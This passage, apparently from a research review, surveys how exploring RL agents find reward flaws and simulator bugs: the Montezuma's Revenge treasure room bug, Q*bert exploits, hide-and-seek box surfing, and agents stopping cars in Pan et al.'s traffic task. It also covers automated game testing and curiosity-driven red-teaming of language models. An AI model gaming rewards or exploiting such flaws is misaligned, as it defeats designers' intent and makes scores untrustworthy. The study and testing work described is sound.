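The score kept the search in the treasure room. In the fourth step, a sequence that reaches a known cell with more points replaces the old one, so each gem produces a better entry for the same cell. The replacement also resets the count of how often the program has chosen that cell. Under the formula above, the reset raises an exhausted cell's weight from close to 1 to more than 4, so the search is again likely to start from the treasure room. Ecoffet and colleagues don't trace this effect, but it follows from their rules. They introduced the reset because a better route to a cell may also make it a better place to explore from, which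 is sensible when a higher score means progress.

They also planned to train on the highest-scoring sequences, which would have favored recordings that used the bug. The policy would have had difficulty avoiding the bug, because the backward algorithm moves the starting point back only when the agent matches the recording's reward. If a recording got its points from twenty extra gems, the agent would have to make up those points somehow, and the easiest way would be to use the bug too.

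The usual safeguards in Atari research would probably not have prevented this. Sticky actions, which randomly repeat the agent's last action, disrupt exploits that depend on exact timing, but this one consists of holding the joystick in one direction. Clipping the rewards wouldn't have helped much either, because the gems keep appearing.

To keep the bug from inflating the scores, the researchers removed every sequence whose level was lower than the highest level in the same archive. This works because a trapped player can't advance, so a sequence that reached level 2 can't have used the bug in level 1. They then took the best remaining sequence from each of the 57 runs, formed five random groups of ten, and trained one policy on each group.

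The five policies averaged 43,763 points, compared with 34,900 for a human expert. They finished the first level in 99.8% of test games, so they hadn't rediscovered the bug there during training, since a trapped player never finishes the level. The filter removed only recordings, so the game's reward still contained the flaw.

The filter depended on the researchers recognising the behaviour, which players had already documented, and knowing that it blocks progress to the next level. A simulator that a company has written for its own robots has no community of players to document its bugs. In the 100 search runs, the average best score with the bug included was 57,439. This isn't directly comparable with the policies' 43,763, because the search runs used the game without randomness. But a researcher who looked only at scores would have had little reason to suspect that anything was wrong.

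The rule also fails if a run triggers the bug in the treasure room of level 2 and never reaches level 3, because the trapped sequence is then at the highest level in the archive and passes the filter. This would have been rare in these experiments, because only one of the 100 runs finished level 2. Applying the rule requires the level number, which the search did not have.

### What counts as a new place

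In other runs, Ecoffet and colleagues gave the search more information. They defined each cell by the player's position on a coarse grid, the room, the level, and the rooms where the player had found the keys they were holding. Simple hand-written code read this from the screen. The table compares the two versions in Montezuma's Revenge.

| | Cells from shrunken images | Cells from position, room, level and keys |
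|---|---|---|
| Search runs | 100 | 50 |
| Frames per run | 1.2 billion | 600 million |
| Average rooms found | 35 | 238 |
| Runs that finished level 1 | 57% | 100% |
| Average best score in the search | 57,439 | 148,220 |
| Best sequences that used the bug | 51 of the 57 that finished level 1 | None |
| Average score of the trained policies | 43,763 | 666,474 |

Because the program had the level number, it could also favour the farthest level. It multiplied a cell's weight by 0.1 for each level the cell was behind the highest one reached, so once a run had reached level 3, a cell in the first treasure room had a hundredth of its former weight. Ecoffet and colleagues say this is why these runs spent less time on the bug. None of the best sequences used the bug, so they didn't need a filter.

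Go-Explore's developers added the preference for higher levels to make exploration faster, and it reduced the exploit as a side effect. It helped because level is a second measure of progress, and the bug raises a trapped player's score without raising their level.

The bug may also be less useful than it seems to a player that can reliably reach later levels. The best policy in these experiments scored 18,003,200 points over 1,441 levels in 28.7 hours of game time, or about 12,500 points per level and 174 points per second. A trapped player would beat that rate only by collecting a gem at least every six seconds or so, and the paper does not report how fast gems appear. But for a search that almost never got through level 2, gems were by far the easiest points left.

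The definition of a cell also matters in Pitfall, a game with 255 rooms and only 32 treasures. When cells were shrunken images, the search reached only about 22 rooms and found no reward, because many rooms look identical and the program treated them as places it had already visited. When cells included the room number, the search visited all 255 rooms and its best sequences averaged 70,264 points. The first search would have missed a flaw in one of the identical rooms for the same reason it missed the treasures.

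Dividing game states into cells too finely also causes problems. With 16 levels of brightness, the Pitfall search found up to 30 rooms and then ran out of memory. A television showing random pictures would presumably have a similar effect, since almost every picture would count as a new cell.

### Rollovers, lost lives and scores near a million

The 2021 paper *First return, then explore*, by the same team, describes two faults in the Atari emulation software. One is the score rollover in Montezuma's Revenge, which the emulator reports as a loss of a million points. Clipping would have reduced this to a penalty of one point, but the team had switched from clipping rewards to multiplying them by a constant for each game, so the penalty was as large as the reward for 1,000 gems. The team repaired the fault, and one of their agents later often scored over 40 million.

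The other fault is that a player on their last life can't move on to the next level in the emulated game, although they can in the original. This affected a version of Go-Explore that returns to stored cells by playing instead of restoring saved states. During the search, it trains a policy to follow the stored route to a chosen cell. The game doesn't deduct points for a lost life, so the policy learned to die on purpose to skip dangerous spots or get back to a room's entrance faster. As a result, it often arrived in the treasure room on its last life and got stuck. The team solved this by ending the episode at the first death.

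Whether dying on purpose is an exploit depends on what the designers wanted. In Pitfall, a character that dies reappears on the left side of the room, so a player who enters from the right can skip every hazard in between by dying. Ecoffet and colleagues deliberately allowed this in their Pitfall experiments. In Montezuma's Revenge, they ended episodes at death from the start, mainly because this made the player's room easier to track.

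In the version that learns to return, the search and the training happen together. The policy's reward is the game's reward, limited to between −2 and 2, plus a bonus for reaching each cell along the stored route. The policy also learns by imitating the sequences in the archive. This version has the advantage of needing neither saved states nor a separate robustification phase. But in the 2019 experiments, the researchers removed the bug after the search and before the training. When the two happen together, a flaw that the search finds can start to shape the policy before anyone has looked at it.

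The 2021 paper also contains results that nobody seems to have examined for exploits. Using saved states and automatically chosen cell sizes, the search beat the average human in all 55 Atari games tested. In at least seven games, including Asterix, Frostbite, Q\*bert and Video Pinball, its average best score was between 998,000 and a million. In Frostbite it was 999,990, while the average human scored 4,335 and the best earlier algorithm 10,003. So many scores just below a million suggest that the limit came from the score counter rather than the search.

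Such scores don't prove that the search used a bug, because a program that can save the game at any moment and retry may be able to play almost perfectly for a very long time. But Machado and colleagues mentioned exploitable bugs in Q\*bert, where the search scored 999,975, about 38 times the best earlier result. The team trained policies on only eleven games, none of them among these seven, because training on the rest would have taken too much compute and other algorithms already played them well. Whatever the search found in the other 44 games therefore stayed in the archive.

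### The busy highway

Because the search runs in a game without randomness, it can also find solutions that depend on luck. Ecoffet and colleagues call this the busy-highway problem, in which an agent has to cross a road full of fast cars. There is a safe bridge some distance away, and walking straight across is too dangerous for any policy to do reliably. But the cars move identically every time the emulator is restored, so some sequence of steps will get across, and the search will eventually find it.

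Suppose the road has ten lanes and random steps have a one-in-ten chance of getting across each one. An agent that starts from the roadside every time crosses on average once in ten billion attempts. A search that saves its position after every lane needs about ten attempts per lane, or about 100 in total. The sequence across the road is shorter than the one over the bridge and earns the same reward, so it replaces the bridge sequence in the archive. This leaves only recordings that no policy can reproduce for robustification.

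The fault here is in the search, not the reward, since crossing the road is what the designers wanted. An exploit that needs a lucky arrangement of cars, or a button press on one exact frame, will often fail once robustification adds randomness to the game. The treasure room bug needs neither, so robustification probably wouldn't have filtered it out.

The team suggests giving robustification more recordings, some of which might use the bridge, or running the search several times with different random events to see which routes keep working. The version that returns by playing has some protection, because it has to cross the road again on every return. It could also record how often it reaches each cell, and avoid replacing a reliable route with a shorter one that usually fails. The team did not need this in its own experiments, because the problem never became serious.

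### Sparse rewards and the robot shelf

The same team argues that exploration makes reward flaws less common. Suppose a designer wants a household robot to go to the coffee machine. The simplest reward is sparse, given only when the robot arrives. An ordinary agent may never arrive by chance, so the designer is tempted to write a dense reward that also encourages getting closer. This may lead the robot into a dead end near the machine, or to reward hacking, such as knocking over furniture or driving through a wall to get there. According to *First return, then explore*, attempts to write dense rewards are a common cause of reward hacking. An algorithm that explores well enough can use the sparse reward, which gives the designer fewer opportunities to make a mistake.

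The argument is plausible, since each additional reward is another rule that can be wrong. But a dense reward can avoid this problem if the designer builds it with potential-based shaping.

The team's robot experiment shows that an agent can learn a hard task from a sparse reward. A simulated robot arm with nine joints must pick up an object and put it on one of four shelves, two of which are behind latched doors. It receives a reward only when the object is on the correct shelf. PPO without an exploration bonus trained for a billion frames in each of 20 runs and never received a reward.

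A version with a count-based bonus also failed, even though it used the same cells as Go-Explore and trained for two billion frames. The team examined 20 of these runs and found signs of derailment. In every run, the agent discovered how to touch the object and how to close both sides of the gripper around it. But in 18 of them, it gripped the object less than a tenth as often as it touched it, although gripping gave a larger bonus. The agent had found the grip but couldn't repeat it reliably. This is some of the best evidence for derailment, which was mostly a hypothesis in the Atari games.

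Go-Explore's search found a way to fill each shelf within 20 million frames. The team then trained 200 policies, 50 for each shelf, and 198 of them succeeded in more than 98.5% of attempts.

Rewarding the robot only for putting the object on the shelf did not fully capture what the designers wanted, because the object also had to stay there. The team therefore added a penalty of −1 for taking it out again. They also let each training episode continue for up to 54 steps after the object was in place, so that an object that fell or slid out would count against the policy. These corrections were small compared with a dense reward for every movement of the arm.

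The search also found different ways to satisfy it, with some sequences placing the object gently on the shelf and others throwing it in. The team welcomed the variety because different recordings make robustification easier. Throwing is fine for a block in a simulator, but the paper's example of such a task involves a cup. A reward that allowed throwing a cup would be flawed, and the designers would have to add another rule about how to handle it.

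Human knowledge also entered the experiment through the cells, which recorded the gripper's position, whether it was touching or holding the object, and how far any door and latch had moved. A designer writing a dense reward would probably have used much the same measurements. Using them to define cells is safer, because a poor choice of cells only makes the search less efficient, while a poor dense reward can train the robot to do the wrong thing.

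The experiment did not include an agent with a dense reward, so it doesn't show that such a reward would have been hacked. The treasure room bug shows that a game with sparse rewards can still have a reward flaw. A sparse reward leaves the designer fewer rules to check, but finding the remaining mistakes requires a strong search. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that such a search is also useful for finding bugs in games and simulators before release, and that it could look for simulated catastrophes from which agents could learn to be careful.

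## Exploits found without a novelty bonus

Go-Explore reached the treasure room bug with a search that keeps returning to places it has rarely seen. Other agents have exploited games and simulators without a novelty bonus or an archive. Undirected exploration protects designers from distant flaws in the game of twenty states, but these agents still found flaws, usually because something else in their training partly replaced a bonus.

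### Starting partway through a recorded game

*Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) introduced the backward algorithm that Go-Explore's developers later used for robustification. Salimans and Chen recorded one game of about 15 minutes that scored 71,500 points, using a tool that let them rewind and correct their mistakes. They then trained an agent in 1,024 copies of the game, starting near the end of the recording and moving the starting point earlier whenever at least 20% of attempts matched the recording's score from there.

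The agent learned with PPO from the game's score and explored only through the randomness of its actions. An entropy bonus kept that randomness from disappearing too soon. This bonus rewards the policy for spreading its probabilities over several actions, whatever state the agent is in, so it is not an exploration bonus in the sense used here. Training took about 50 billion frames, or two weeks on 128 GPUs.

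The trained agent scored 74,500. It mostly followed the recording but picked up more diamonds, and about four and a half minutes into the video it used a key that had reappeared after enough time had passed, which let it take a different route. An extra key is valuable because the first level has more doors than keys. Salimans and Chen had not known that keys could return, but they call this a feature of the game and don't describe it as a bug, so it is less clearly an exploit than the treasure room bug. They reported it without changing the game or the reward.

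In this case the starting points helped the agent find the reward, as a novelty bonus would. Salimans and Chen show that, in a row of N states with a reward only at the far end, an agent that always starts at the beginning needs on the order of 2^N steps to find the reward. An agent that starts next to the reward, and whose starting point is then moved back one state at a time, needs on the order of N² steps.

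But the agent explores only near the recorded route. In the twenty-state game, a recording of the intended behaviour would contain a single press of "left", so the agent would never start in a later state, and the faulty state would be as hard to reach as before. So a designer who trains from demonstrations should worry most about flaws close to what the demonstrator did.

The result also comes from a single run, because repeats would have required too much computation, so nobody knows how often such an agent would discover the key. The policy was fragile, and its average score fell to 10,000 with sticky actions.

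### Random changes to a whole network

Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained Atari players with an evolution strategy, a method from the 1970s that needs no gradients. Each round has three steps:

1. The program makes 798 copies of the current network and adds random noise to all 1.7 million weights of each copy.
2. Each copy plays one game, always taking the action it rates highest.
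3. The program ranks the copies by score and moves the network toward a weighted average of the best 50.

"Back to Basics: Benchmarking Canonical Evolution Strategies for Playing Atari" tested a simple evolution strategy three times on each of eight games, using 400 processors for ten hours per run. It reports two exploits in Q\*bert, a game about jumping between platforms while enemies give chase.

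In the first, the agent stops trying to finish the level. It waits until an enemy is next to it, then jumps off the platform, and the enemy follows and dies. Chrabaszcz and colleagues say that the agent loses a life but earns enough points for the kill to gain a new one, so it can repeat the cycle. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of stories from researchers who use simulated evolution, say instead that the game fails to count the jump as a lost life, and that the bug was already known.

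The second exploit was new. The agent finishes the first level and then jumps around, apparently at random. For reasons nobody has explained, the game does not move on to the second level, but the platforms blink and the agent collects points until the time limit, reaching almost a million. According to Lehman and colleagues, the previous best score was around 24,000, and the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know of the bug.

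The network triggered the bug in only some of its 30 test games. It scored low in 22 of them because each game began with a different random delay. This fits Machado and colleagues' remark that exploiting Q\*bert's bugs takes perfect timing. The network's average was 263,242, about what eight scores just under a million would produce. The other two runs averaged 16,673 and 5,137, so apparently only one of the three runs found the bug. None of three runs with another evolution strategy averaged more than 12,775.

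Chrabaszcz and colleagues published videos of both exploits and presented them as evidence that evolution strategies find different solutions from standard reinforcement learning. They did not repair the game or change the reward.

Their method does not record which states it has visited, so its exploration is undirected. But it adds noise to the weights, and a changed weight affects the agent's choices for the whole game. Suppose a network treats all twenty states alike, so that a single number decides between "left" and "right" everywhere. Noise that flips this number sends the agent down the entire row in one episode. An ε-greedy agent with the same network would almost never reach the end. If every state had its own parameter, noise in the weights would have no such advantage.

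The ranking also affects how strongly a lucky discovery is reinforced. With the paper's weights, the best copy contributes about 8% of the average, whether it won by one point or a million. Ranking removes the effect of the reward's size, much as clipping does, but a copy that uses an exploit will still come first whenever the exploit works.

The same method got stuck in other games. In Seaquest, most runs produced an agent that dives to the bottom, shoots left and right, and soon dies because it ignores its oxygen supply. So evolution strategies are not strong explorers in general. An agent can miss much of a game and still find a serious bug in it.

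### Opponents that make old strategies fail

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. For the first 40% of each episode, the seekers cannot move and nobody receives a reward. At each step after that, the hiders receive 1 if the seekers can see none of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers receive the opposite. Agents can grab objects and lock them in place, but receive no reward for doing so.

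The agents trained with PPO against opponents that used the same policy. They explored through random actions, with a small entropy bonus and no reward for novelty. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers were climbing in with ramps, and 10 million later the hiders had learned to lock the ramps far away. Baker and colleagues expected no further strategies to emerge.

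After a total of 380 million episodes, or about 91 billion steps, the seekers began to "surf". A seeker brings a box to a locked ramp, climbs onto the box and rides it to the shelter. This works because the simulation lets agents push themselves along even when their feet are off the ground, and a box moves with the agent holding it. The reward matched what the designers wanted, which was for seekers to see the hiders, but surfing relies on physics they had not intended.

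Baker and colleagues did not patch the physics, and the hiders learned to counter the exploit by locking every box before building their shelter. They had, however, added a penalty of −10 for going too far outside an 18-metre square, to keep the agents in a reasonable space. They also mention hiders that ran out of the environment behind boxes and agents that exploited inaccuracies in the physics engine. They call for research on building environments without such flaws.

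Competition pushed the seekers to change strategy. Once the hiders had locked away the ramps, the seekers' old strategy stopped working, and any new way into a shelter earned a high reward. The seekers had already learned to climb ramps and move boxes in earlier stages, so surfing required only a few new steps. Random variation in the environment also helped. The agents went through all six stages when teams, boxes, walls and starting positions varied, but reached only two with a single fixed layout and no walls.

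The amount of experience matters too. In 380 million episodes of the game of twenty states, an ε-greedy agent that prefers "left" in the first state and has no preference later would reach the faulty state about 36 times. Undirected exploration that would probably miss a flaw in a short run can therefore find it in large-scale training. But with forty states, the same agent would almost certainly never reach the faulty state in that many episodes.

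In a variant of the game, 50 food pellets lay in the middle of the room, and the hiders had to keep the seekers from eating them. The designers expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food, but after about 70 billion steps they learned to push the immobile seekers into a corner during the preparation phase and wall them in with boxes. This is a legitimate way to protect the food, but how quickly the hiders discovered it depended on a rule that penalized them for going near the walls after the preparation phase. Without the penalty, the strategy appeared in half as many steps. When the penalty also applied during the preparation phase, the strategy took twice as many steps as in the original variant, and the hiders used a long box to push the seekers from a distance.

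### Hide-and-seek agents compared with curious ones

Baker and colleagues also trained agents in the same simulated world with novelty bonuses. Of these cases, this comes closest to a controlled comparison of exploration with and without a bonus. The count-based bonus was 0.1 divided by the square root of the number of visits to a state. The program sorted each measurement, such as a box's position along one axis, into 30 bins. The experimenters tried three definitions of a state: the positions of the boxes alone, their positions together with rotation and velocity, and everything a group of one to three agents could observe. They also tested random network distillation on the full observations.

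Counting only the boxes' positions produced the most movement of both agents and boxes. With richer definitions of the state, the agents moved less, and the boxes much less. On the full observations, random network distillation did slightly better than counting. Counting probably failed with the richer definitions because the number of possible states grows so quickly. The two coordinates of one box give 900 combinations of bins, and every further measurement multiplies that by 30. Soon nearly every state is new, so the bonus is about the same everywhere and gives the agent no reason to move a box. Baker and colleagues conclude that counting, unlike competition, needs a person to choose the interesting measurements.

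Baker and colleagues then retrained the agents on five new tasks, such as counting hidden objects and placing boxes on marked sites. On three of the tasks, agents from hide-and-seek did slightly better than both agents from count-based training and agents that started from scratch. The count-based agents were better at counting objects, and Baker and colleagues say the differences were not drastic.

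The paper does not compare how often each kind of agent used the faulty physics. The curious agents had no hide-and-seek reward that a fault could have helped them collect, they started in a quarter of the area, and some of them were alone. The comparison supports only the narrower conclusion that a bonus can leave an agent doing less with the objects around it than competition does, so an agent without a bonus can have more opportunities to run into a fault in the physics.

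### Simulated evolution and faulty physics

Simulated evolution makes random changes to a population of designs and breeds from those with the highest fitness, a score that serves as the reward. Lehman and colleagues describe several searches that selected designs by fitness alone and still found faults in a simulator.

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved creatures made of blocks, and some of those he bred for swimming moved at impossible speeds by rapidly twitching small body parts. His simulator calculated motion in short time steps with the Euler method, a simple approximation whose errors grow with fast movement. For an object bouncing on a spring, the basic version of the method multiplies its energy at every step by

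1 + (ωh)²

where ω measures how fast it bounces and h is the length of the step. If ωh is 0.01, the object gains 0.01% per step, which hardly matters. If it bounces ten times faster, it gains 1% per step and has about 2.7 times its original energy after 100 steps. Twitching thus supplied free energy. After Sims patched this fault and another in how the simulator handled collisions, the creatures evolved realistic ways of moving.

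Nick Cheney and colleagues found a similar fault when evolving soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, and the robots evolved to have very few. Their lowest cells sank into the ground during each long step, and the simulator corrected this by pushing them up, so the robots vibrated quickly across the floor. The researchers raised the minimum size, increased the damping on contact with the ground and changed how the program chose the time step.

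A flaw can also be so easy to reach that finding it takes hardly any search. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software for braking aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected this to take many generations, but programs got nearly perfect scores almost immediately. They applied so much force that the number became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, so the fitness function scored the landing as perfectly gentle.

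Two of the other stories in the collection are not evidence about how much protection undirected exploration gives, because the search was designed to find variety. Both used MAP-Elites, an algorithm that keeps the best design found for each kind of behaviour, much like Go-Explore's archive. In one experiment, it had to move a box to as many places as possible with a robot arm whose gripper the researchers had disabled. It found ways to hit the box that forced the gripper open and made it close around the box. In the other, a six-legged robot had to walk with every possible combination of foot contact. For the combination with no feet touching the ground, it turned over and walked on its elbows.

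### Larger models and flawed rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine deliberately flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on these rewards with standard methods, including PPO, and measured the agents' performance on the rewards they considered correct. They then made the networks 100 to 10,000 times larger, depending on the task.

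In five of the nine cases the flawed reward led to a lower true reward, and in four of those the drop came suddenly at a certain network size, which is called a phase transition. In one traffic task, the agent controls cars merging onto a highway and is rewarded for their average speed, although the designers want short journeys. Small networks learned to merge. Larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp so that traffic on the highway didn't have to slow down. For example, if one car out of twenty stands still and the other nineteen drive at 30 metres per second, the average speed is 28.5. If merging slows all twenty to 25, the average is lower, although every car completes its journey.

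An agent can find out what happens when it stops a car without visiting any remote state, so every network could have found the flaw, but only the larger ones learned to exploit it. Pan and colleagues do not establish why. Exploration was probably not the main obstacle in these cases, and a designer who had tested only small networks would have missed the problem.

They also varied other abilities. In Riverraid, an agent trained for longer on a reward that underpenalised jerky flying at first improved on both the flawed and the true reward, then lost true reward. Finer control over the cars in a traffic task also lowered the true reward, but the flawed reward stayed roughly constant. In most cases the two rewards were positively correlated over the agent's own experience, even when the agent was exploiting the difference between them. This matches the game of twenty states, where the intended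 and actual rewards agree almost perfectly until the agent visits the faulty state.

An unplanned exploit also appeared in Riverraid, where agents earned reward for staying alive and shooting as little as possible. Some agents triggered a simulator bug that stops the plane at the start of the level while the game keeps running, so they collected the survival reward without flying. However, larger networks in that experiment generally flew better and scored well on both rewards, so greater capability did not always lead to worse results.

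The count of five depends on what Pan and colleagues chose as the true reward. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. This counts as misalignment only because the true reward was the cost to the patient, and some patients would prefer the larger networks' treatment.

As a remedy, Pan and colleagues proposed detectors that compare an agent's actions with those of a small, trusted network and flag large differences. Each detector they tested did little better than chance on at least one task. The study's networks were tiny by the standards of current language models, and one trusted policy had only four hidden units.

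### How far the stories can be trusted

Without a novelty bonus, the kind of flaw agents find depends on how they are trained. Agents that start from a demonstration find flaws near the recorded route. Random changes to a population of networks find flaws that one consistent change in play can reach. Agents trained against opponents find whatever beats the current defence, and training at large scale makes agents more likely to find flaws that require a short sequence of lucky actions. A designer who expects undirected exploration to miss a flaw has to check whether any of these methods could reach it, but none of the cases shows an agent crossing a long stretch with no intermediate reward by random actions alone.

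The stories do not show how common such exploits are. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers on mailing lists for surprising results, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes, which they describe as a "greatest hits" collection. Nobody counted the experiments in which nothing odd happened. But exploits are also underreported, because researchers usually fix the bug, rerun the experiment and publish only the final version.

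Chrabaszcz and colleagues give a better basis for an estimate because they report all three runs on each of their eight games. But they found the exploits by watching the agents play, so they could have mistaken a less obvious exploit, worth a few thousand extra points, for skill.

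## Novelty search used on purpose to find faults

Game companies pay testers to look for the kind of fault that researchers found by accident in Q\*bert and hide-and-seek. The testers spend hours in unfinished games trying to walk through walls, leave the map or get stuck. Researchers have begun to use exploring agents for part of this work, and others train language models to search for prompts that make another model misbehave. Nobody releases the searching agent, so it does little harm if it learns an exploit.

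### Three ways to search a game map

In *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues (2021) at the games company Electronic Arts trained PPO agents, without a novelty bonus, to reach goals in small 3D levels. The agents received a reward for moving toward the goal and an equal penalty for moving away. In one level, a wall lacked its collision mesh, the invisible surface that stops characters from passing through. The trained agents soon learned to walk through the wall because it was a shortcut. The baseline, a scripted character that followed a navigation mesh (a map of walkable ground that games provide for computer-controlled characters), never used this shortcut.

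A second level contained five spots that trap a character, and the places where agents ran out of time revealed all five. The paper gives no coverage percentage, but its maps of the agents' positions show them spread evenly over the level early in training and following a nearly optimal path by the end. An agent rewarded for reaching a goal therefore tests less of the level as it improves. The agents kept using the hole in the wall only because it helped them reach the goal.

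The same group then dropped the goal. In *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues (2021) trained 320 agents on a count bonus alone, in a map 500 metres square and 50 metres high with elevators, climbable walls and chains of jumps. The program adds a position to its list when an agent is more than 5 metres from every position already there. Otherwise it adds a visit to the nearest one. The bonus is

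bonus = 0.5 · (1 − N / 500)

where N is the number of visits. A new position pays about 0.5, and one with 500 visits pays nothing. Each agent plays for a minute and then restarts from a listed position, usually a rarely visited one, so the method combines a bonus with an archive.

The agents covered 90% of the map's estimated 25,000 positions in about 24 hours. A random baseline with the same restarts reached only the easily accessible areas. The curious agents found a hole that the team had made in a wall and every trap it had planted, along with several unplanned faults. In one, the character got stuck between two objects until the physics engine threw it into the sky. In another, the slope of a corner let agents climb a wall without taking the elevator. The team closed the gap between the objects and changed the slope, after which the elevator was the only way up.

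Lu, Georgescu and Verwey (2022) used only the search phase of Go-Explore in *Go-Explore Complex 3D Game Environments for Automated Reachability Testing*. Their archive holds positions at least a metre apart. Sixteen agents act at random, and each one jumps back to a stored position every 128 steps. The program favours positions it has rarely visited, positions close to a part of the navigation mesh that no agent has reached, or a mixture of the two.

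On a test map of 100 by 100 metres, this search consistently found both planted bugs. One let agents climb the boundary wall and fall off the map, and the other let them enter a solid block. The search reached every target point on the navigation mesh within 200,000 steps, or about half an hour. Searching a city map of 1.5 by 1.5 kilometres took 10 hours on one machine. On the city map and a third map with difficult climbs, an agent with a random network distillation bonus and an agent acting at random both made little progress. Lu and colleagues report these two agents' coverage only as curves.

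The program flags any position more than 3 metres from the navigation mesh as unexpected. On both larger maps, it flagged places where agents had left the intended area. In the city, steering agents toward unreached parts of the mesh covered it fastest but found far fewer distinct positions than steering them by visit counts. This is expected, since the mesh describes where the developers think players can go.

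### Memory or curiosity

The results of the two studies with archives seem to conflict on how well random actions work. In Gordillo and colleagues' map, curious agents succeeded where random actions with restarts failed. In Lu and colleagues' city, an agent with the network-distillation bonus and the same restarts did better than random actions at first but worse by the end.

The restarts probably explain much of the difference. Lu and colleagues' agents restart after 128 steps and Gordillo and colleagues' after 3,000. The longer episodes give an agent time to wander off, and with positions 5 metres apart the archive may not save any point in the middle of a chain of jumps. A random agent then must complete the whole chain by luck, while a trained one can learn to jump. No one has run both methods on the same map, so how much learning helps is unknown. Lu and colleagues found that restarting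 from archived positions chosen at random greatly improved coverage over always restarting at the beginning, and that choosing the positions well improved it further.

### Finding the next exploit

An agent can reach every place in a game without showing whether a player can win unfairly there. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues, 2026), also from Electronic Arts, tests the computer-controlled goalie in a development version of the ice hockey game NHL 26. The agent plays a forward alone against the goalie and earns a reward for each goal, plus smaller rewards for good chances and for moving the puck closer.

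Ordinary reinforcement learning finds exploits in this game but keeps finding the same ones. In twenty independent runs, nine agents scored with a snapshot from the left and eleven with a backhand from the right. A tester would have to improve the goalie against both shots before another run was likely to reveal a third exploit.

The team's method trains agents one after another and withholds the reward for old strategies instead of adding a bonus for new ones. After each agent finishes training, the program records its most common type of shot and its average shooting position over 100 goals. Later agents get no reward for a goal scored with the same type of shot from within 2 metres of that position. Two runs of ten agents each found both of the original patterns and eight more. When the team first showed its results to the game's developers, six strategies matched exploits that human testers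 had already found in sessions lasting hours.

This comparison is the clearest measure in game testing of what directed search adds, because the learning algorithm and the basic reward were the same. However, the returns diminished in a longer run that trained 30 agents in 48 hours, where only three of the last 11 scored often enough to count. The recorded average position can also misrepresent what an agent does. If an agent shoots equally often from two spots 5 metres apart, the average lies 2.5 metres from each, so the next agent can still earn the reward from both spots.

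### Curious red-teaming of language models

Red-teaming a language model means writing prompts that make it give unwanted replies, so that its developers can correct them. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, trained one model, the red-team model, to do this to another, the target. A classifier scores how toxic the target's reply is, and the score is the extrinsic reward. With this reward alone, the red-team model finds a few prompts that work and repeats them, much like the hockey agents. Hong and colleagues added terms to the reward:

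reward = toxicity − β · drift + λ₀ · randomness + λ₁ · B₁ + λ₂ · B₂

The drift term penalises the red-team model for moving away from an ordinary language model, which keeps it from writing gibberish. The randomness term is an entropy bonus. The last two terms measure novelty. B₁ is the negative of the number of short word sequences the prompt shares with all earlier prompts. B₂ is the negative of its similarity in meaning to them, measured with sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a sentence's meaning. A prompt that rephrases an old idea scores well on B₁ but badly on B₂.

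In the first test, the target was GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, which had to continue film reviews. The red-team model trained with curiosity drew out about as many toxic replies as those trained without it, and its prompts were clearly more diverse in wording and meaning. Against two targets that follow instructions, it drew out more toxic replies and wrote more diverse prompts. Hong and colleagues show these gains only as curves over three runs per method.

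Randomness alone did not produce the same diversity. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 2.0, which makes a model choose less likely words more often, increased diversity but left it far below that of the curious model. The entropy bonus by itself slightly increased the variety of meanings and left the variety of wording unchanged. Both are forms of undirected exploration, unlike the novelty terms, which direct the search.

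Meta had trained a version of its Llama 2 model to avoid toxic replies and had reported none on a standard set of prompts, but the method found 196 prompts whose replies the classifier scored as toxic. The four replies printed in the paper's main text, however, are polite and rather confused, and few readers would call them toxic. One, with a score of 94%, explains that the user cannot become a doctor because the user is a language model. Four examples do not show how many of the 196 are false alarms, but they reveal a reward flaw in the tester's own classifier, because a red-team model can earn a high score from it without making the target misbehave.

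### What the later methods changed

*DiveR-CT* (2024) reports that novelty rewards based on past prompts encourage diversity at first but lose their effect as training continues. One likely reason is that they average a prompt's similarity over all past prompts. If a prompt repeats one of 10,000 unrelated earlier prompts word for word, its average similarity to them is only 0.0001, so the repetition barely lowers the bonus. *DiveR-CT* instead compares each prompt with its nearest neighbours, which makes an exact repeat easy to detect.

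In *RedRFT*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared five methods using the same code, including plain PPO, Hong and colleagues' method and *DiveR-CT*. They criticize earlier studies for measuring diversity by the bonus the model received during training, even though the list of past prompts kept growing, and for not removing gibberish first. On their own score, which multiplies toxicity by diversity, *DiveR-CT* did better than Hong and colleagues' method, but none of the five passed 0.5. They then built a variant that uses their diversity measure as its bonus, and it scored much higher than the others. That result is hard to interpret because the variant was trained on part of the score used to judge it. All of these experiments used GPT-2, so they are weak evidence about current models.

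The benefit is less reliable with a larger, 8-billion-parameter red-team model. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) found that reinforcement learning made attacks more effective but on average slightly less diverse than those of the untrained model. Adding a diversity reward sometimes improved both diversity and success on unfamiliar goals, but in other runs training collapsed and produced a very poor red-team model.

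Remembering past tests can also help without a novelty bonus. *SIRAJ* (2025) tests language-model agents that use software tools, and it gives its test generator the cases already written. This raised the average number of distinct tool-use sequences its tests provoked by 55%, from 18.3 to 28.4.

### Searching before training

A designer can use the same kind of search to find faults in a reward function. In the game of twenty states, the simple directed explorer soon reaches the faulty state. If the designer looks at the explorer's records and deletes the reward of 100, an agent trained afterwards cannot learn the exploit, however well it explores. Ecoffet and colleagues could have repaired Montezuma's Revenge in the same way, but they only filtered the recordings.

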